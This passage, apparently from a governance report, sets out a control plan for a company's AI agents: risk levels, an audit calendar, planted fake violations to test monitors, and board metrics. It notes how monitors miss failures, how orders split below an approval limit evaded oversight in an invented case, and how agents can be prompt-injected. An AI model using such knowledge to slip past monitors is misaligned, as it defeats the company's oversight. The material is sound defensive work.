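Adding routine inspections does not always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in India in which the researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

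The inspections the regulator chose found more extreme polluters than the random ones did. The regulator inspected half of the factories less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten inspections. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of how the regulator decides. In the model, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio comes from a simulation, but the experiment itself showed the weak effect of the extra inspections.

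The regulator did this well with poor information about who was polluting, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would cut emissions further. For the result to carry over to AI agents, whoever picks the agents to audit needs some signal of which ones have problems. Complaints, alerts and past incidents can provide it, but new agents and shadow AI have no such signal, and an agent whose failures nobody reports looks the same as one that works properly.

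Work on American safety inspections gives an idea of how much a better signal is worth. The federal programme built its lists from injury rates two years old and then drew workplaces from them at random. Johnson and colleagues estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented under other rules. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on an economics blog, quotes the results:

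| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest average injury rate over four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Highest injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest benefit from inspection predicted by machine learning | 2.2 times as many |

These are estimates from past data, and no agency has tried the rules in a live trial. The simple average gets most of the gain, probably because luck affects a four-year record less than a single year. A company with 40 agents has far too little history to train a prediction model, but it can calculate the average in a spreadsheet, which does almost as well. It should rank agents by their incidents over a year or more, not by which one failed most recently. The ranking works only while the history describes the agent now in use.

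Who pays the auditor also matters. In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, the private auditors who check factories' pollution received a fixed fee, and others rechecked their work at random. 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, reports that false claims of compliance fell by 80 percent compared with the old system, and that the factories polluted less. The finding would apply wherever an AI company chooses and pays its own assessor and can veto the report. It matters less for an internal audit team that already answers to the board, although random rechecks of its work would still cost little.

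### Letting incidents redirect the schedule

The evidence favors auditing on a schedule and using incidents to decide much of where the auditors go next. Staff reports missed nearly all of the harm in the hospitals, so a company can't rely on incidents alone. But the extra random inspections in India added little, so a fixed schedule that ignores incidents wastes effort.

The online appendix from Johnson and colleagues describes how the American safety programme worked. Each year the agency surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces about their injuries. It put about 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and roughly 7,000 more on a secondary one. Where a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software picked some at random. Employers didn't know they were on a list until an inspector arrived unannounced.

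The agency also added some workplaces that had reported very few injuries or hadn't answered the survey, to check whether the reports were accurate. A company could likewise audit some agents that have never triggered an alert or drawn a complaint, since a few of them may not be logging properly.

In ACFE's survey, 80 percent of victim organisations changed their controls after a fraud. Of those, 66 percent introduced or changed data monitoring, and 55 percent introduced or changed surprise audits. The median loss was $120,000 at organisations that made changes and $50,000 at those that didn't, so it seems to take a large loss to prompt changes. Near misses and small complaints could prompt the same changes after a much smaller loss.

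In the invented company, the response to the complaint of 15 June should go beyond changing the purchasing agent's limit. The auditors could take the test that would have caught the split orders and run it within weeks on every agent that can spend money, instead of waiting until January. If it finds nothing in two or three rounds, they can go back to the normal interval. When an audit finds an unapproved power that nobody has misused yet, reviewers should search for its causes as they would after an incident, with the advantage that no one is angry.

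Incidents shouldn't determine the whole audit schedule, because hindsight makes the last failure look like the obvious one to guard against. Keeping part of the work random only modestly reduces the number of problems found. If a targeted hour finds three times as many problems as a random hour, as in the Indian simulation, moving a fifth of the audit hours from targeted to random work lowers the number found by about 13 percent. If a targeted hour finds twice as many, the loss is 10 percent.

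Random audits let the company estimate what share of failures staff or customers report without an audit. Suppose that over a year random audits find 12 failures old enough for someone to have complained, and staff or customers had already reported 3 of them. That suggests people report about a quarter of failures, though with only 12 cases the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent. If the estimate stays low as cases add up, the company should spend more on audits and monitoring. If it is high, the company can audit less often and use the time to handle complaints faster.

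## A worked control plan for one organisation

The invented company doesn't have enough staff to run every check on all 40 of its agents. Its plan therefore starts by sorting them, so that staff spend most of their checking time on the few that could do serious harm.

### Three risk levels

For each agent, the company asks what it can change, whether the company could undo the change, and what data it can reach. The worst of the three answers sets the level.

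| Level | What it can change | Can the company undo it? | Data it can reach | Agents | Sessions a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Money, access rights, live systems, or messages to outsiders | No, or only at a cost | Health, pay or payment-card data | 6 | 10,000 |
| Medium | Internal records | Yes, from a backup or change history | Other personal or confidential data | 14 | 30,000 |
| Low | Nothing, or drafts that a person checks | Nothing to undo | Public or general internal information | 20 | 60,000 |

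The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists these three among the factors that determine how much damage an agent could do. It also lists factors that make failures more likely, such as an agent's freedom to choose its own steps. The company leaves those out of the levels because it can't measure them well. Reid and colleagues note that there is often no agreed way to estimate the failure rate of even a single agent. The company can still use these factors to decide which agents to check first within a level. For example, an agent that reads email from strangers, which may contain prompt injections, comes before one that reads only the company's own files.

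A company should treat an action as reversible only if it can undo the harm as well as the change in settings. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-automation company, lets an agent handle about 60 percent of its IT support tickets without an engineer, on the grounds that Dayos can fully reverse these actions. These tickets include access requests. IT can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but by then the person may have read files they shouldn't have seen.

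The invented company sorts agents because an agent's account holds all its permissions at once, although sorting tasks, as Dayos does, is more precise when one agent does several kinds of work. The purchasing agent was rated medium in January, when it could only recommend, and high in March. If an agent can pass tasks to another agent, the company should rate it as if it had both sets of permissions. For example, an agent that reads customer contracts is rated medium on its own, but high if it can pass work to an agent that emails outsiders.

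### The control calendar

| When | Check | Who is responsible | Evidence kept | What triggers escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Fixed rules on payments, deletions, spending and data leaving the company; a model-based monitor reads each finished session | Information security | Session logs, alerts and the time of each decision | A critical alert, or no decision within the time limit |
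| Daily | A script compares live permissions and model versions with the inventory; a test alert checks that the alarm works | IT | List of differences, arrival time of the test alert, and a log fingerprint held outside IT | A power nobody approved, or a test alert that doesn't arrive |
| Weekly | Total exceptions by supplier and bank account; check 500 outputs against their sources | Risk team, with staff who know the subject | Totals, errors found and the running total | A supplier over the limit, or a running total over its alarm level |
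| Monthly | Match agents' logs with the systems they change; update the lists of AI tools | IT | Unmatched actions and new tools | An action missing from the log, or an unknown agent |
| Monthly | Run 13 or 14 planted tests | Internal audit | Sealed list of tests, and how far each one got | A serious test case that nobody acted on |
| Quarterly | For each high-level agent, confirm its rights, try to get round its limits and switch it off during a session | Risk team, with IT | Signed list of rights, test results and time to stop | A broken limit, or an agent that keeps running |
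| Yearly | Audit all six high-level agents and four others picked at random | Internal audit | Samples, findings, and an owner and deadline for each fix | A failed control on a high-level agent |
| On any change of model or permission | Set the risk level again, rerun fixed tests and approve any wider power | Business owner asks, risk team approves, IT applies | Old and new settings, test results and the approval | A change that went live without approval |

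Escalations from continuous and daily controls go to the on-call security staff, who can pause an agent. Escalations from less frequent controls go to the head of risk, and also to the audit committee if a control has failed on a high-level agent. Escalations about the risk team's own work go to internal audit.

The quarterly tests need different attempts for different agents. IMDA gives an example from the property company City Developments, whose agent answers staff questions about the business. The consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about four areas of the business, such as a hotel's revenue. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts to check for leaks. The invented company could run the same kind of test on any agent that reads pay or customer data.

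These intervals are starting points. After a year, the company will have its own figures for failures and losses and can put them into the formula for audit intervals.

### Planted tests

A planted test is a harmless fake violation that the company inserts into normal work to see whether the monitoring and staff respond. For the purchasing agent, the auditors might register a fake supplier whose bank account belongs to the company, then submit three €4,000 requests. For an agent that reads customer files, they might create a file of invented customers and send it from the agent's account to an address the company controls.

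The auditors can run a script that commits a violation through the agent's account, which tests the log, the monitor and the staff together. Tempting the agent to commit the violation is often not enough, because a well-behaved agent may refuse, leaving nothing to catch. Adding an invented session to the monitor's input is easier, but doesn't test the log.

Suppose the auditors run 40 tests in a quarter and record how far each one gets:

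| Stage | Tests that got this far |
|---|---|
| Planted | 40 |
| Appeared in the log | 38 |
| Flagged by a rule or the monitor | 33 |
| Staff made the right decision in time | 30 |

Monitoring and staff together caught 30 of the 40 tests, an estimated recall of 75 percent. With so few tests, the 95 percent range is about 60 to 86 percent, and four times as many would narrow it only to about 68 to 81 percent. If the company catches 26 of 40 next quarter, chance could easily explain the drop. The stage at which each miss happened may therefore be more useful than the total. Two of the misses are for IT to fix, five for whoever writes the rules and the monitor's instructions, and three for whoever trains and schedules the reviewers.

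Real failures are probably harder to catch than planted ones. Duan and colleagues' program, for example, did far better on planted errors than on natural failures. Testers can plant only failures they have thought of, and the people who built the monitor have probably thought of the same ones. A planted failure, such as a fake supplier with no order history, may also look odd to a reviewer. Some planted failures are harder to catch, though, because a tester who knows the rules can stay just below every limit, while an agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to hide it.

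The cases also become less useful with reuse. If the security team adjusts the monitor after each miss, the monitor will soon catch the old cases whether or not it has improved at anything else. The company could keep 16 cases from one quarter to the next, so that results stay comparable, and write 24 new ones. If the monitor catches 15 of the 16 old cases and 15 of the 24 new ones, the total is still 75 percent, but the 63 percent on the new cases is the better guide to how well it works. The best new cases come from complaints, near misses and audit findings, with the details changed. The auditors should also vary who writes the cases, which agents the cases use and when they run, including at weekends.

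Too many planted tests may lead reviewers to dismiss strange alerts as probable tests. At this company, about 58 ordinary alerts a month reach a person, and the planted tests add 11, so about one alert in six is a test. Staff should treat every alert as real, and the auditors should reveal a test only after someone has made a decision or the time limit has passed.

### Measures for the board

The board needs a few numbers each quarter, and each one needs a second number that shows when the first is misleading.

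| Measure | Invented quarter | How it can mislead | Show beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of approved agents' sessions that the company records and checks | 97% | It leaves out agents nobody knows about | Estimated number of tools missing from the inventory |
| Median detection delay | 3 days | It leaves out failures nobody has found, and hides the slowest ones | The longest delay |
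| Share of problems the company's own checks found before anyone complained | 21 of 28 | It rises if complaining gets harder, or if the checks find many trivial problems | Number of complaints, and the same share for serious problems |
| Alerts closed on time | 195 of 207 | Staff can close alerts without reading them | Share of flagged planted tests that staff handled correctly |
| Overdue fixes | 2 of 11 | Owners can move the deadline | Fixes past their original deadline |

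Better checking can make the detection delay look worse. Suppose the quarter's seven serious failures ran for 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 days, a median of 3. If an audit then finds four old failures that had each run for more than 100 days, the median doubles to 6. It rose because the company now knows about more of its failures, and the board should hear that explanation along with the number.

A fall in alerts is even easier to misread. The monitor normally flags about 509 sessions a month before the second check. If it flags 310 one month, the agents may be behaving better, or the monitor may be missing some of the records. The number of sessions that reached the monitor usually shows which. If 61,000 arrived instead of 100,000, the monitor flagged the usual share, and IT should look for a broken log feed. Anthropic's filters for contractors' chats likewise logged no alerts while they were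 switched off.

To calculate the second and third measures, the company has to record how and when it found each problem. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs a certification standard for agents called AIUC-1, recommends including both details in a common format for incident records. It made this recommendation in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

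IMDA suggests also measuring how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to review them, to spot those who approve actions without checking. Review time can conflict with the measure of alerts closed on time, because a manager who pushes staff to close alerts faster may lead them to approve actions unchecked.

### Reviewer hours, and half the budget

The hours below are assumptions for the invented company, at 15 minutes per alert and two minutes per output.

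| Work | Hours a month | With half the budget | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs against their sources | 72 | 18 | 125 a week instead of 500 |
| Yearly audits | 35 | 20 | Each high-level agent every two years |
| Quarterly tests of high-level agents | 16 | 8 | Twice a year |
| Matching logs and updating the inventory | 12 | 8 | Low-level agents once a quarter |
| Reviewing changes | 12 | 12 | Nothing |
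| Alerts from rules and the nightly script | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| Planted tests | 9 | 5 | 40 every six months |
| Alerts from the monitor, after the second check | 5 | 5 | Nothing |
| Total | 171 | 86 | |

The full plan takes the work of a little more than one full-time person, spread over several departments. If the budget halves, the company should cut most of the output checks first, because that saves 54 of the 85 hours. The remaining 125 checks should cover outputs whose errors are unlikely to draw complaints. The company would then need about 12 weeks, instead of about five, to notice a rise in the error rate from 2 to 3 percent.

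If the organisation has to cut controls, it should cut the change reviews and the nightly script last. They take at most 22 hours a month, and either could have stopped the March change before any supplier used it.

The company can also save hours by giving agents less power. The quarterly tests and yearly audits of the six high-level agents take 46 hours a month, or nearly eight per agent. If letting the purchasing agent approve exceptions saves the department less time than that, the company should stop allowing it.

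The organisation can also reduce its computing bill. The monitor costs $12,500 a month if it reads every session, but would cost $5,000 if it read only the sessions of high- and medium-level agents. The fixed rules would still cover the other sessions.

### Compared with Singapore's framework and AIUC-1

Singapore announced its framework for agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from its digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is guidance, so nobody certifies that a company follows it.

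AIUC-1 does lead to a certificate. Accredited outside auditors assess the controls around a particular agent, while AIUC tests the agent itself and issues the certificate. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that AIUC has accredited, the auditors review the agent's code, settings and logs, and AIUC tests it with thousands of hostile prompts. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AICPA, the American accountants' institute, joined AIUC in October to offer such a certification.

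| | The company's plan | Singapore's framework | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Only above an agent's limit | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments | A supplementary control |
| Testing in use | Quarterly for high-level agents, by the company's own staff | Continuous testing, with audits "at regular intervals" | By outsiders, at least every three months |
| Off switch | Tested every quarter for high-level agents | Ways to take an agent offline | An optional control |
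| Unapproved agents | Monthly search | A central register of agent identities | Outside the scope of a certificate |

Singapore's framework goes further than the plan on human approval, but IMDA also describes arrangements where a person approves only payments above a set amount. The split orders got round that kind of limit. IMDA recommends blocking an action by default when no approver can be reached, and training staff so that they can still do the work by hand. The company should adopt both. The €400 cost of a pause depends on somebody in purchasing still knowing how to handle an exception, which the company can check during the quarterly off-switch test.

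The framework lets each organisation decide how often to audit. The closest it comes to specifying an interval is its example of Dayos, where a reviewer checks a selection of the agent's automated tickets biweekly.

AIUC-1 is stricter than the plan about outside testing. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a consultancy's guide to the standard before its July 2026 revision, says that a certificate lasts 12 months and lapses without technical tests at least every three months. These tests cover harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. An internal agent with limited data access faces fewer requirements. Outside tests of all six high-level agents every quarter would probably cost the company too much, but one or two a year would show whether its own testers are missing problems.

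A buyer can't assume that staff will be able to stop an agent certified to AIUC-1, because AIUC's own mapping of the standard marks the control for human intervention as optional. Yet AIUC recommends in its submission that financial firms test whether staff can pause an agent, and Bengio and colleagues make interruptibility one of their ten principles.

AIUC both tests the agents and issues the certificates, and it discloses its commercial interest in certification. It warns that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a customer has set up the agent properly, and that relying on a few assessors could create false confidence across many firms at once.

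AIUC lists more changes that should prompt a new assessment than the plan does, including a new customer group, a new business line and a near miss. Its list would cover an agent that moves from office supplies to medical equipment with the same model and permissions. The company should add these triggers to its calendar. IMDA and AIUC would also both have called for a review of the March change, since it gave the agent more autonomy and a new approval threshold. But purchasing told nobody about that change, so the plan still needs the nightly script.
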